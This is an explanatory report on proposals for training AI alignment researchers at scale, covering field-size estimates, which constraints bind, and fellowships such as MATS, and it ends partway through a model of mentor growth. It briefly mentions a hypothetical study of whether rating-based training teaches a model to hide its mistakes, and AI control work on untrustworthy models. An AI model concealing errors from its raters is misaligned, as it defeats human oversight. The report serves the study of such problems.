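# Proposals for training AI alignment researchers at scale, from mentorship to government-funded schools

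## What alignment researchers do and what has been proposed to produce more of them

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. The term also refers to research on that problem. Alignment is part of AI safety, a wider field that also covers testing systems for dangerous abilities, keeping them secure and governing their use. Capabilities research makes AI systems more able, whether or not it makes them safer. Many people who work on alignment think the field has far too few capable researchers, and some of them have turned to field-building, which means enlarging or improving a research field rather than doing its research. They have set up courses, paid fellowships and university groups, and have proposed much larger projects, including dedicated universities, state-funded schools, specialised education from childhood and the genetic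 enhancement of intelligence.

The method AI companies used to make the early chatbots behave, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, illustrates the technical difficulty. Human raters give a model's answers a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and training pushes the model toward the kind of answer they approve of. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a forum essay from March 2023, granted that the method worked pretty well on the models of the day but argued that it would probably fail on systems more able than people, because people cannot reliably supervise work they cannot follow. A rater can tell whether a recipe makes sense but will have more trouble finding one deliberate flaw in ten thousand lines of code. The essay described the companies' best guess at a remedy as "scalable oversight", a loose set of attempts to extend human supervision step by step as models improve.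 It also complained that very few people were working on the problem.

Alignment researchers take different approaches. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is computing from the numbers inside it. Evaluators build tests that show whether a model can do something dangerous, or will misbehave given the chance. AI control researchers assume that a model may be untrustworthy and design checks that limit the harm it could do. A small group works on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals.

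Most of this work consists of experiments on language models, and an ordinary month is much like one in any other branch of machine learning. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether training on human ratings teaches a model to hide its mistakes. She spends the first days reading earlier papers and discussing with colleagues what "hiding" would look like in a transcript, because a bad measure would undermine the experiment. Then she writes code, or directs an AI coding tool to write it, that trains one small model on ratings from people who can see certain errors and another on ratings from people who can't. Some runs fail because of simple errors, such as a mislabelled file. When a run succeeds, she reads a few hundred outputs by hand, discovers that half of the apparent concealment comes from the wording of her prompts, and changes the experiment. By the end of the month she may have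 one graph she trusts and a few pages of draft, and she meets with her supervisor to discuss whether the question deserves another month. That decision depends on research taste, the ability to judge which problems and approaches are worth pursuing. A theorist doesn't do training runs and spends the month mostly on writing definitions, attempting proofs and finding counterexamples.

Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023) describes three routes into alignment research. A person can take a job at a company, a charity or a government body; do a research degree and stay in academia; or join a training programme with a mentor and then do independent research funded by grants.

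### How many people do this work

McAleese also estimated in 2022 that the field had about 300 full-time equivalents in technical work and 100 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. (Two people who each work half-time make one full-time equivalent.) His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) raised those figures to roughly 600 and 500, or 1,100 in all. The technical figure comes from a list of 70 organisations, 67 of them still active, with 604 full-time equivalents between them. For each organisation, McAleese checked the team page, LinkedIn, and the group's publications and their listed authors, then made what he describes as an intuitive guess.

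The technical field seems to have doubled in three years, but some of that increase comes from better searching. Counting only the organisations on the 2025 list that existed in 2022, each at its 2025 size, gives a 2022 total of 386 rather than 300. Growth from 386 to 604 is a little over 50%. Many of those organisations were smaller in 2022, so actual growth was probably faster, though the list doesn't show by how much. McAleese's fitted curve, which starts in 2010, gives growth of 21% a year for technical staff. Extrapolating that rate for another year gives about 730 in autumn 2026, but no newer comparable count seems to have appeared to test this.

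Several readers thought the total too low. One noticed that estimates for past years kept rising, with the figure for 2016 going from fewer than 50 technical researchers in the 2022 analysis to more than 100 in the 2025 analysis. The reader reasoned that if McAleese keeps finding people who had already been in the field for years, the present figure must be missing people too, perhaps another 50 to 100%. That would put the technical field at 900 to 1,200. McAleese's reply weakens this inference somewhat, because part of the increase comes from a change in method. His old model assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily, while the new one assumes that each has had its current size since its founding, so Google DeepMind adds 30 safety researchers to the total for 2010.

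The way the list was compiled is a better reason to suspect an undercount. It covers organisations that present themselves as doing AI safety, so it will miss university researchers who work on alignment under other labels, and much of the work in China. McAleese's figures for the big companies, including 40 people at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind, also look low. One commenter believed that DeepMind's safety team alone had passed 40. *Safety Research & Resources*, a secondary wiki page, attributes to the careers charity 80,000 Hours an estimate of "several thousand people" working on major AI risks when researchers in companies and academia are included. That second-hand figure covers a broader group, so it conflicts with McAleese's count less than it seems to. A fair reading is that about 600 people held dedicated technical jobs at recognisable safety organisations in 2025, and that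 the number doing technical safety research in some form was likely above 1,000.

McAleese's entries add up to 122 people in interpretability, 100 in evaluations and 8 in agent foundations. Each organisation has a single label, so all 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability. A school that taught mostly abstract mathematics would prepare its students for a very small part of the present job market, although some people think that part needs talent most. The list also includes groups that mainly train or house other researchers, such as MATS, a mentored fellowship programme, with 20 people.

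Whether 600 or 1,200 is a lot depends on the comparison. In the discussion under his count, McAleese compared the field to the Human Genome Project, which had about 3,000 researchers, and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, which had about 2,000. He concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. He got those numbers from ChatGPT with web search, so they are good for orders of magnitude at most. Both projects are also remembered because they succeeded. A commenter replied that having too few people would be a much worse mistake than having too many. Another estimated that the capabilities field was growing by 30 to 40% a year. If that is right, alignment has grown more slowly than capabilities.

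### From a team of three to a government's budget

Early proposals to change this were small. *AI Safety field-building projects I'd like to see* (Akash, 2022) listed eleven projects that one to three people with the right skills could test in a few weeks and turn into something ambitious within a few months. One was a global talent search, run through contests, workshops and research fellowships. It had two versions, because nobody knew whether the field lacked a handful of exceptional thinkers who had never heard of alignment or a thousand full-time researchers one to three tiers below them. Another was a larger version of MATS, with more exercises to develop research taste. A third involved reading through mathematics, decision theory, computer science and philosophy to find established researchers whose work was relevant to alignment, then approaching them directly.

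Akash warned that such projects needed an unusually well-qualified team and could do harm if the wrong people ran them. A commenter said a MATS organiser had told them that a rival programme could not survive alongside MATS, because only about 15 people could do that kind of mentoring. Akash answered that moderately experienced researchers could also mentor newcomers, much as graduate students supervise undergraduates. This disagreement over mentor capacity, or how many newcomers experienced people can supervise well at once, bears on nearly every later proposal, whatever its budget.

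In 2023 Nicholas Kross, a software engineer, asked what a funder as rich as the United States government could do for alignment, first in a comment under McAleese's funding overview and then at greater length in a forum post, *Alignment Megaprojects: You're Not Even Trying to Have Ideas*. He accepted that the field may lack talent more than money, as is often said. But he argued that if the bar for a useful contribution is extremely high, the field needs to spend far more on finding and producing people who can clear it, and the programmes that would do so may well lack money. He pointed to the American government's generosity toward leading mathematicians and physicists in the twentieth century, and to basketball teams that "check up on anyone over 7 feet that's breathing".

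Several of the items on his list have nothing to do with training. He suggested a guaranteed income of indefinite length for everyone who works solely on alignment, a move of all alignment researchers to one place with low or no rent (by force, possibly), and a worldwide halt to the training of large AI models. The rest concern the supply of researchers:

- a whole school system, or at least a network of universities with university-level funding, devoted to alignment and to rationality in the style of the Sequences, a long series of essays on clear thinking by the alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky;
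- genetic engineering, focused training from a young age, or other extreme ways of developing talent;
- deeper and better-funded studies of whether supposedly unteachable skills really are unteachable, and how fast and how thoroughly people can learn them. His example was security mindset, the habit of asking how a system could fail or be made to fail, rather than how it is meant to work.

Kross added that if a shortage of trainers holds training back, funders should pay for the training of trainers.

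Kross gave each idea only a line or two, with no curriculum, budget or entry standard, and he did not estimate how many graduates of an alignment school would go on to do alignment research. He saw scale as the main obstacle. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that makes grants to individual researchers, does not have the US government's resources, and he thought that ideas like his could not be done at the margin or with partial funding, though he allowed that some might shrink to "mere megaprojects". The *Megaprojects* page on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, defines a megaproject as one that could use $100 million or more a year.

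Kross's all-or-nothing claim looks wrong for at least one of his own items. A study of whether security mindset can be taught could start with two classes, only one of which takes the course, and a final test that is new to both. Kross himself soon proposed cheaper ideas, including a "formalization office" that would pay mathematics graduate students to check, prove or disprove alignment researchers' results, and "Mathopedia", a teaching wiki for the mathematics that theoretical alignment work needs. He also suggested recruiting at universities and conventions that attract top computer-security people. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community*, a later dialogue between Kross and another writer, returns to the office and the wiki and describes them as ideas that don't need a great deal of money but would be easy to enlarge.

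These proposals vary widely in cost. By McAleese's account, MATS cost less than $1 million in total in 2023, when it took about 60 of 460 applicants for its summer programme. A megaproject would cost at least $100 million a year, and a national school system would cost more again. The table below lists the main proposals in rough order. The payers are judgements based on scale. The times are estimated from ordinary lengths of study and run from a programme's launch until the first people it trains could do research.

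| Proposal | Who could pay | What it needs | Time to first researchers | State in alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting people who already have the skills | Private grants | A team of one to three | Months | Exists |
| Courses and technical bootcamps | Private grants | Teachers and a syllabus | Weeks to months | Exists |
| Mentored fellowships | Private grants | Experienced researchers with time to supervise | Months | Exists |
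| Rationality curricula, and studies of "unteachable" skills | Private grants, or a research council | Instructors and a way to measure the result | Unknown | Workshops exist; large studies proposed |
| Doctorates at existing universities | Foundations or research councils | Professors who know the subject | 3 to 6 years | Exists |
| A dedicated university network | A megaproject funder or a government | New institutions and faculty | About 10 years | Proposed |
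| State-funded specialist schools | A government | Schools, teachers and entrance tests | 10 years or more | Proposed |
| Specialised education from childhood | A government | Early selection and a full course of schooling | 15 to 20 years | Proposed |
| Genetic enhancement of embryos | A government, or parents | Reproductive medicine, then all of the schooling | 25 years or more | Proposed |

Everything in the table that already exists depends either on institutions that were already there or on a few people and a grant. The large proposals have to create the institution first, which takes years as well as money. A child born in 2027 turns eighteen in 2045 and would finish a doctorate in the 2050s. One speaker in *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* supported enhancement only for adults, arguing that advanced AI would probably arrive before anyone could raise a new generation of researchers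 and set them to work.

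## The argument that the field is short of people, premise by premise

The proposals for training alignment researchers in large numbers share an argument that their supporters seldom write out in full. It has four premises:

1. More able researchers would speed up alignment research.
2. The number of able researchers is the binding constraint, meaning the input whose increase would raise output now, while more of the others would not.
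3. Training programmes can create able researchers, and don't merely pick out people who would have done the work anyway.
4. The gain is larger than what the same money would achieve elsewhere.

A ten-week fellowship can go ahead even if the evidence for any of these premises is weak, since it costs little and its organisers can change it the following year. A government that builds a school system commits itself for a decade or more before the first graduate starts work, so it needs much better reasons to believe all four.

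### Would more researchers speed up the work?

The main reason to think the field is short of people is that it is small. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* estimated that there were roughly 300 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher in 2023, and counted about seven people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team in a company of about 400. The field has grown since. But in *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment*, a 2026 online dispute, even a participant who objected to "almost nobody" estimated that a few hundred people were doing direct alignment work. A hundred more good people would be a large addition to a group that size.

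New researchers might still find less than the people who came before them. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), by yams (a forum name), Jones and colleagues at MATS, draws on interviews with 31 senior researchers, organisation leaders, funders and policy experts. A reader objected that if a hundred people already study interpretability, they have probably made the easiest discoveries. One author replied that many interviewees wanted something like fifty more experimenters, ten people to manage them and one or two people with original ideas. The author thought each research agenda could absorb more than a hundred experimenters if it had the managers and, to a lesser extent, the money. But employers can name such numbers in an interview without committing to hire anyone, so the numbers are weak evidence of the experiments' value, even if they are good evidence of a backlog.

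John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, makes a deeper objection in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He thinks most of his colleagues work on easy problems instead of the ones that matter, like the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because the light is better there. He imagines two computer science graduates who each spend a few months in a programme such as MATS. One picks a hard problem, realises correctly that she is getting nowhere, and moves to policy work. The other picks an easier problem, produces small results that he can show people, and gets another grant. After enough rounds of this, most of the field consists of people like him, whether or not their problems are important. A much larger training system that rewarded visible results would produce more researchers like him.

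Wentworth assumes that the popular problems are the wrong ones, and refers doubters to other essays. One later reviewer replied that much of what he dismisses is a sensible preference for tractable problems, and that he was wrong about the technical background of MATS participants. Another found the essay insightful but thought that researchers with good taste could do great work by following their curiosity. The objection therefore depends on a technical dispute about which problems matter, and a training programme has to take a side in that dispute when it chooses its syllabus and mentors.

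Adding researchers could also do harm. Aaron Gertler's *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026), a career review for 80,000 Hours, acknowledges that some people think the field has done more harm than good, for instance by drawing attention to AI's economic potential and so speeding up its development. Gertler answers that such people can support the work they approve of. A donor choosing between small projects can do that, but a school has less control because its graduates can take their machine-learning skills to any employer.

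### How to tell which constraint binds

People have argued for years over whether the field is short of talent or short of money. Four kinds of evidence are relevant. If well-paid jobs stay open for months, people who can fill them are scarce. If pay for one skill rises faster than pay for similar skills, employers are competing for it. If employers turn away many applicants who could do the work, there are more capable people than jobs. If good projects fail to get grants, money is short.

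All four are easy to misread. A job with three hundred rejected applicants may have attracted only two who could do it. Gertler describes roughly this pattern, in which some jobs draw hundreds of applicants, but the few who have what the employer wants tend to receive several offers. An older essay, *There should be more AI safety orgs*, argued from its author's own hiring round that organisations were rejecting too many talented people and that the field needed more employers. Both accounts can be right if they describe different levels of seniority.

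Pay is an even poorer guide to which skills are scarce. According to Gertler, the median technical job pays more than the median field-building job, although he considers good field-builders very hard to hire. In an ordinary market, employers would bid up pay for the scarcer skill. In this field, many employers depend on grants, and they compete with AI companies for engineers but with almost nobody for people who run fellowships.

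Vacancies can also understate the need for people. MATS repeated its study in the last quarter of 2025, with John Teichman conducting 23 interviews. It found that some large organisations had work for more people and could absorb them, but internal headcount limits kept them from hiring.

Training programmes have had an easier time finding money than the small research organisations their graduates hope to join. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, since renamed Coefficient Giving, opened a call with no closing date for courses, fellowships, bootcamps and other projects that bring people into work on AI risk. It said it expected to decide most applications within eight weeks. By contrast, yams and colleagues describe research organisations with fewer than ten staff as generally limited by funding.

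### An example with invented numbers

Suppose every new researcher needs basic training, a mentored place to learn research, and a job afterwards. The number of new researchers each year is then min(A, M, J), the smallest of the numbers of trained applicants (A), mentored places (M) and jobs (J). All the numbers below are invented. The third row makes a change to the first, and each later row adds a change to the row above it.

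| Change | Trained applicants | Mentored places | Jobs | New researchers | What now binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 600 | 150 | 100 | 100 | Jobs |
| A new school doubles the applicants | 1,200 | 150 | 100 | 100 | Jobs |
| No school; funders pay for 150 more jobs | 600 | 150 | 250 | 150 | Mentored places |
| 300 more mentored places | 600 | 450 | 250 | 250 | Jobs |
| 500 more jobs | 600 | 450 | 750 | 450 | Mentored places |
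| 450 more mentored places | 600 | 900 | 750 | 600 | Applicants |
| The school opens now | 1,200 | 900 | 750 | 750 | Jobs |

The same school adds no researchers in the first row of the table and 150 a year in the last, although its teaching is no better in the last row than in the second.

Real fields are less rigid. When applicants outnumber places, mentors can choose better people, so a larger pool may raise the quality of new researchers without raising their number. An increase in one supply can also increase another. Some of this year's new researchers will be mentors in several years, and one of the 2024 MATS study's authors estimated that each manager makes room for five to ten more experimenters. Supporters of megaprojects can add that a government could fund the mentors and the employers as well as the school. That answers the objection, but the price then has to include all three.

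### What employers say they lack

yams and colleagues sorted researchers into three rough types. Connectors have original ideas that link theory to experiment, and they use those ideas to decide which experiments deserve the effort. Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from each result what to try next. Amplifiers know enough to follow the research but do their best work as managers, organisers or communicators.

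In 2024 the safety teams at the largest AI companies most wanted experienced iterators, who could work through a backlog of planned experiments. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also wanted iterators most. Most of these small organisations had formed around one connector's ideas and had little need for another connector. Those with ten to thirty staff most wanted amplifiers, and the need became strong at around twenty. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team commented that managers were the most important people the team was trying to hire, and that the study undervalued engineers. Few employers wanted connectors, although many aspiring connectors apparently applied to MATS.

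One reader pointed out that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. This is a strong objection, because a person with a new research agenda may be most valuable in an organisation that doesn't exist yet, and no hiring manager can report that vacancy. The MATS team replied that it had deliberately said little about what new organisations would need.

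By late 2025 employers had become more demanding. The technical organisations that MATS interviewed still preferred iterators, but they wanted people who needed very little supervision, and a majority expected connectors to become more valuable within two years. BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, reports much the same in *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. The hiring managers it spoke to struggled to find people who cared about AI risk and could lead work independently from the start.

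Surveys that reach beyond technical teams give a different list. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) draws on answers from 38 leaders of AI safety organisations. They found it hardest to hire chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know the field. The list includes no technical researchers of any kind. 80,000 Hours published the list in a newsletter without saying how many leaders named each profile, so the order means little.

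Job advertisements suggest the same about senior posts. In *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, Weronika Zurek analysed three years of AI safety and security listings on the 80,000 Hours job board, up to March 2026. The board tagged 43% of them as needing research skills, more than any other kind. At AI companies, however, 49% of listings called for information security and 37% for research. Among 349 leadership posts, 52% called for management and fewer than 9% for research. Zurek warns that employers fill many posts, especially senior ones, without advertising on the board. Advertisements also show which skills employers want rather than which they struggle to find, so a skill that is easy to hire for could still appear in many listings.

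MATS, BlueDot and 80,000 Hours all recruit, train or advise people who want to enter the field, so they benefit from the belief that it needs more people. That is a reason to discount their general enthusiasm. But it also makes the interviews in which MATS found too little room for juniors more believable, because MATS trains juniors and the finding goes against its interest.

### Juniors without jobs, and jobs without managers

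Gertler reports that two fieldbuilding organisations, Kairos and Constellation, estimated that fellowships would train around 2,000 AI safety researchers in 2026. McAleese counted 1,100 people in the whole field in 2025, including policy staff. The comparison is loose, because some fellows are students who won't look for work immediately, some attend more than one programme, and McAleese probably missed people. Even so, the field would have to grow extraordinarily fast to employ that many trainees, nearly tripling in a year on these figures.

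Few advertised jobs are open to people early in their careers. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) took 69 open roles directly from the recruitment systems of eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6%, about four jobs, were early-career roles, meaning that they had an entry-level title or a stated minimum of two years' experience or less. About 46% had explicitly senior titles. Eleven roles stated a minimum, and the median was four years. The 6% could easily be too low, because the sample covers one day at eight organisations and most of the remaining titles gave no sign of seniority. The overall pattern agrees with what the employers told MATS.

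MATS attributes the problem to a shortage of mentors. An organisation without enough senior people to supervise juniors hires only people who can work alone. A bad hire would also do it serious harm, so it trusts a recommendation from someone it knows more than a degree or a publication. Fellowships help by letting a mentor watch a newcomer at work, but several employers thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision.

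Hiring takes a lot of time on both sides. *New talent is coming to AI safety* estimates that applicants might collectively spend thousands of hours on a single post, while employers sort through a growing number of applications, some of them prepared with AI. It suggests joint recruitment rounds and shared lists of candidates who have already passed an assessment. Both would cost far less than a new school and might bring in some of the able people employers now turn away.

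Organisations struggle to fill the posts that would let them take on more juniors. Gertler reports that IAPS, an AI policy institute, received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship but only a few qualified ones for a job helping to run it. He also says that experienced researchers sometimes have to manage people because nobody else can, even when they would be more useful doing research. Ryan Kidd of MATS, on the podcast *Into AI Safety*, called amplifiers the "low hanging fruit" of field-building.

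Kidd extended the argument to founders in *AI safety undervalues founders* (November 2025). He wrote that the field gives more status to researchers and prolific writers than to people who start organisations, which discourages founders and slows everything that depends on them. He disclosed that he is a founder and that he had less support for his claims than he would have liked. A critic replied that more people should start organisations but disagreed that the problem was an inability to scale. The critic also pointed out that the most obvious founders in AI safety are the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. An organisation that begins with safety in mind can end up building the most capable AI systems, so the number of new organisations is a poor measure of progress.

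On this evidence, the second premise is false as its supporters usually state it. The field has plenty of people who have finished a first training programme but is short of people who can direct work, supervise others or run an organisation. A school for beginners would produce more of these people only after its graduates had worked for some years.

### Making researchers or picking them

A programme's graduates may do well because it taught them a great deal or because it admitted people who would have done well anyway. The programme's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. The research phase at MATS lasts ten weeks, while the necessary skills usually take years to develop, so yams and colleagues acknowledge that they find it more reliable to select people who are "90 percent of the way there" than to start even a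 very fast learner from scratch.

The remaining gap may still matter. The same authors think iterators are fairly simple to develop by giving people with proven technical ability a problem and a community. A recruit from the general job market may need six months or more. Connectors take far longer, because people learn to reason about AI safety mostly by arguing about it with experienced researchers, who have little time.

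Estimates of a whole programme's effect depend heavily on assumptions. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. Gertler calculates that if the courses made each of those 1,000 about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot would deserve credit for nearly 100 careers. At 1% it would be ten, and at 50% it would be 500. We can't tell which percentage is right from the number of alumni in jobs. Gertler also cites a Coefficient Giving survey of several hundred people in the field, which relied on their own recollections and had no comparison group. Over 60% of them named a field-building project among the most important influences on their choice of path.

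Wentworth has tried to train people for the hard problems and concluded that nothing can replace years of technical study. This counts against bootcamps but partly supports the larger proposals, since a university or specialist school could provide those years. But physics departments already provide them, which weakens the case for the larger proposals. Wentworth recommends recruiting people at about the level of a postdoctoral physicist, whose education would benefit the field without alignment funders having to pay for it.

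### Do a few exceptional people do most of the valuable work?

Some people in the field think a handful of researchers produce most of what matters. Gertler calls talent "heavy-tailed", meaning that the best performers are considerably more productive than their colleagues, and says the gap between the top two candidates for a job is often large. Wentworth thinks people below a certain level of ability and knowledge don't see how to approach the core problems at all, so adding more of them doesn't help. Neither measures how output varies between alignment researchers.

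A researcher who co-wrote the 2024 MATS study took the other side, borrowing the physicist Paul Dirac's remark about a period when "second-rate physicists could do first-rate work". Alignment is young, its researchers disagree about basic concepts, and much routine experimenting remains. The researcher also expected five iterators, an amplifier and a connector to achieve more together than thirty iterators would. If so, even an exceptional thinker needs a supply of ordinary good researchers, and counting each person's contribution separately makes little sense.

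Even if research talent is heavy-tailed, the case for mass training also depends on how well programmes can identify the best applicants. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten out of a thousand applicants would each do as much useful work as a hundred ordinary researchers. A programme with a hundred places and a perfect entrance test would admit all ten. If the test were no better than a lottery, it would admit one of them on average, and the only way to be sure of getting all ten would be to train all thousand applicants. A funder who believes that a few researchers are far more productive than the rest should therefore care most about how early anyone can identify them.

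Employers can seemingly identify iterators fairly early. yams and colleagues say they can compare candidates' publication records, or how long candidates take to reach the same score on a programming test. Connectors are much harder to identify. A few interviewees thought a measure of general intelligence would work, but more of them thought several experts need to talk with a candidate, usually over weeks. This takes time from senior people, who are already scarce. A national entrance exam would probably find many future iterators but miss a good number of connectors.

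Supporters of small programmes sometimes add that the best researchers found the field without being recruited. That may be true of the well-known researchers, but considering only them leaves out people of equal ability who never came across the subject.

If ability is spread fairly evenly, mass training is worthwhile as long as there are mentors and jobs for the graduates. If a few people matter far more than the rest and tests can identify them, a talent search with generous support would cost much less than mass training. The choice is harder if nobody can identify those few in advance. A cheap first stage open to many people would then make sense, with expensive teaching only for those who go on to do well in real research.

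### What else the money could do

The budget of a training programme, even one that produces good researchers, could instead pay salaries at a small organisation that already has a research plan, or bring in an experienced manager from another industry. yams and colleagues found that organisations often successfully hire amplifiers who have had little previous exposure to AI safety, because ordinary businesses train people in management all the time. In the invented example, creating 150 new jobs added 50 researchers a year from people who had already finished their training, while the school added none.

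That comparison uses today's shortages, but a school's first graduates would appear in about ten years. Forecasts over even a short period have been poor. The people MATS interviewed in 2024 gave no consistent picture of what the field would need later. When the second study appeared, a reader asked how well the first had held up. MATS replied that it had not formally checked, but its impression was that the three types still held and demand had shifted toward people with connectors' strengths. Somebody designing a curriculum in 2027 would have to guess what employers will want in 2037. The safest guess is a broad education in mathematics, computing and experimental work, which universities already offer.

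## Mentored research fellowships

Universities teach mathematics and computing well, but few students get to practise alignment research alongside a professional. Mentored fellowships give newcomers that practice through paid, fixed-term research under a mentor. MATS, whose initials now stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, is a good programme to study because it has published a lot about its methods, including some of its mistakes.

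### A fellow's path through MATS

Applicants first choose broad research areas, called tracks, and later apply to streams within them. A stream is a research agenda led by one or more mentors. The mentors rank the applicants and the applicants rank the streams. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, each successful applicant then receives a single offer through a matching process that uses both rankings. The Winter 2027 cohort will work 40 hours a week for twelve weeks in Berkeley or London. MATS will pay fellows $1,600 a week and cover their travel, housing and weekday meals.

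The streams on MATS's *Summer 2026* page choose fellows' projects in very different ways. In an agent foundations stream, mentor and fellow aim to settle on a topic by the second week. In a cybersecurity stream, the mentors set the direction and leave the tactics to the fellows. A large group of mentors from Anthropic, Redwood Research and elsewhere shares a "megastream", which opens with a session where dozens of researchers pitch projects. Fellows try some of them out for about a week and then submit their preferences. From the second week, whoever pitched a project is the main mentor of the fellows assigned to it.

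Mentors and fellows meet for at least an hour a week and message each other in between. One mentor in AI control uses the hour to go through the fellow's research log. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group, two or three hours a week is fairly common.

A research manager employed by MATS also meets most fellows and mentors weekly. The manager tracks progress, helps with stalled projects and may give career advice. The job grew out of a narrower coaching role, which five people held in summer 2023. These coaches kept what fellows told them confidential from mentors. MATS came to think that strict confidentiality wasted useful information, and planned to let coaches tell mentors about research problems if the fellow agreed. When MATS asked fellows what grant they would have accepted in place of the coaching, the median answer was $750 and the average was $3,705. One fellow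 answered $40,000 and confirmed that the figure was intended. Most fellows, then, found the coaching mildly useful, and a few found it very valuable.

Halfway through, each fellow submits a research plan. In 2023, the plan had to describe the danger that motivated the research, explain how the project would reduce it, and give a schedule. A staff member and seven alumni graded the plans, which averaged 74 out of 100. Fellows lost more marks on the first two parts than on the schedule. The programme ends with a symposium, where fellows present their results in talks or posters.

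Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and about 80% of those who apply get one. The decision depends on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's plan and presentation. In January 2026 MATS reported that about 75% of all fellows continued, and that extensions made up about 60% of fellows' total time in the programme. Most fellows therefore serve an apprenticeship of nine to fifteen months, which partly addresses the concern of employers who thought three months too short to judge whether someone can work alone.

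### From 60 fellows to 120

The figures below come from MATS's accounts of four cohorts, including MATS's *Summer 2025* page. The last column is simple division.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | about 38 | 2.0 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The number of fellows doubled in three years while the number of mentors rose almost sevenfold. Some of the newer mentors share fellows with a colleague, so the 100 mentors in 2026 each did less mentoring, on average, than mentors did in 2023. Even so, a fellow in 2026 competed with fewer others for a mentor's attention.

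MATS moved to three cohorts a year in 2026 by adding its first autumn cohort, from 28 September to 4 December. Three cohorts the size of the summer 2026 one would total 360 fellows a year.

### Other fellowships

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is cheaper and much less intensive. It pairs students and professionals with mentors for three months of remote work, usually 5 to 20 hours a week. An earlier version of its website describes SPAR as a volunteer programme, so it is not strictly a fellowship, but many people use it as a first step towards one. SPAR offered 46 projects in spring 2025 and more than 130 a year later. For the round in between, it expected to accept over 200 participants.

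The Anthropic Fellows Program began as a pilot planned for 10 to 15 people, and more than 200 have taken part since early 2025. Anthropic's researchers pitch projects, and fellows choose one and shape it with their mentor over four months. Anthropic reports that over 65% of fellows have published work from the fellowship and over 35% have joined the company full-time. In its advertisement for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic stated that over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers and over 40% had received a full-time offer. The difference doesn't necessarily show a decline, because people can refuse offers, a paper can exist before it is published, and the more recent fellows may still be writing. Anthropic also used the advertisement to ask for people interested in a permanent job there, so the fellowship is partly a way for the company to assess potential employees.

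OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship in April. The first cohort started on 14 September 2026 and will finish on 5 February 2027, so it has no results yet. Fellows get credits for OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) noted that the announcement came hours after a *New Yorker* report that OpenAI had dissolved two of its safety teams. Outside fellows can produce papers, but they are a poor replacement for staff who can inspect unreleased models.

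| | MATS | SPAR | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10–12 weeks, then 6–12 months for most | 3 months, part-time | 4 months | Nearly 5 months |
| Pay | $1,600 a week, plus housing | Unpaid, by its earlier description | $3,850 a week in the US | Monthly stipend |
| Mentors | From companies, charities, universities and government | From a similar range, some more junior | Mainly Anthropic staff | OpenAI staff |
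| Results so far | 75–80% of alumni in the field, by its own count | Nearly three times as many projects in a year | Over 65% published, over 35% hired by Anthropic | None yet |

### Is there still a shortage of mentors?

The 2022 estimate of about 15 suitable mentors looked right at first. MATS had 15 the following summer and said it was limited by mentor time. It had turned away only about two people who offered to help. By the winter of 2024–25, this had changed. MATS received applications from 87 prospective mentors, who together asked for 223 fellows, but it expected to have about 80 places. For summer 2025, 115 people applied to mentor.

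Several causes are fairly clear, though no one has measured how much each contributed. MATS made mentoring easier by finding the fellows, housing them and giving them research managers, so a busy scientist could take part for an hour or two a week. Mentors also get help with their own research, which is a good reason to volunteer. The programme expanded to include governance and security, which brought in people the 2022 estimate may not have covered. The field also grew, and some former fellows became mentors. Nina Panickssery, for example, was a fellow in summer 2023, joined Anthropic and has since mentored in several MATS and SPAR cohorts.

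Programmes also set different standards for mentors. SPAR usually looks for people with as much research experience as a late PhD student or a MATS fellow. This standard is much like the one Akash suggested in 2022. It greatly increases the supply of mentors, but someone one year ahead of a fellow probably can't teach much research taste.

The figure of 223 places overstates the real capacity, because it adds up how many fellows the applicants said they expected to accept, and they faced no penalty for giving a high number. Not all of the 87 applicants were good candidates, and MATS took about 38. Some of those mentors then accepted fewer fellows than MATS offered them. MATS went to its waiting list and gave extra places to other mentors, but still finished with 77 fellows, three short of its target. The real capacity that winter was therefore between 77 and 223, and probably well below 223.

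A shortage of mentors no longer limits the size of fellowships at their present scale. MATS was turning away willing mentors because it couldn't support them all. Employers complain that they lack people to supervise juniors, but they need a much longer commitment than fellowships do. One hour a week for each of 120 fellows over twelve weeks comes to 1,440 hours, less than one person's working year. Even if the true figure is several times higher, it is small when spread over 100 mentors. A manager who hires a junior researcher takes on years of supervision and has to deal with the consequences if the hire goes badly.

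### How fast mentors can multiply

A national programme would need far more mentors than MATS has. Supporters of large-scale training can reply that fellows become mentors in turn, so the supply grows by itself. A simple model shows how quickly that could happen. Let M(t) be the number of mentors in year t. Each mentor supervises f fellows a year, a share s of those fellows become mentors D years later, and a share d of existing mentors stop each year. Then

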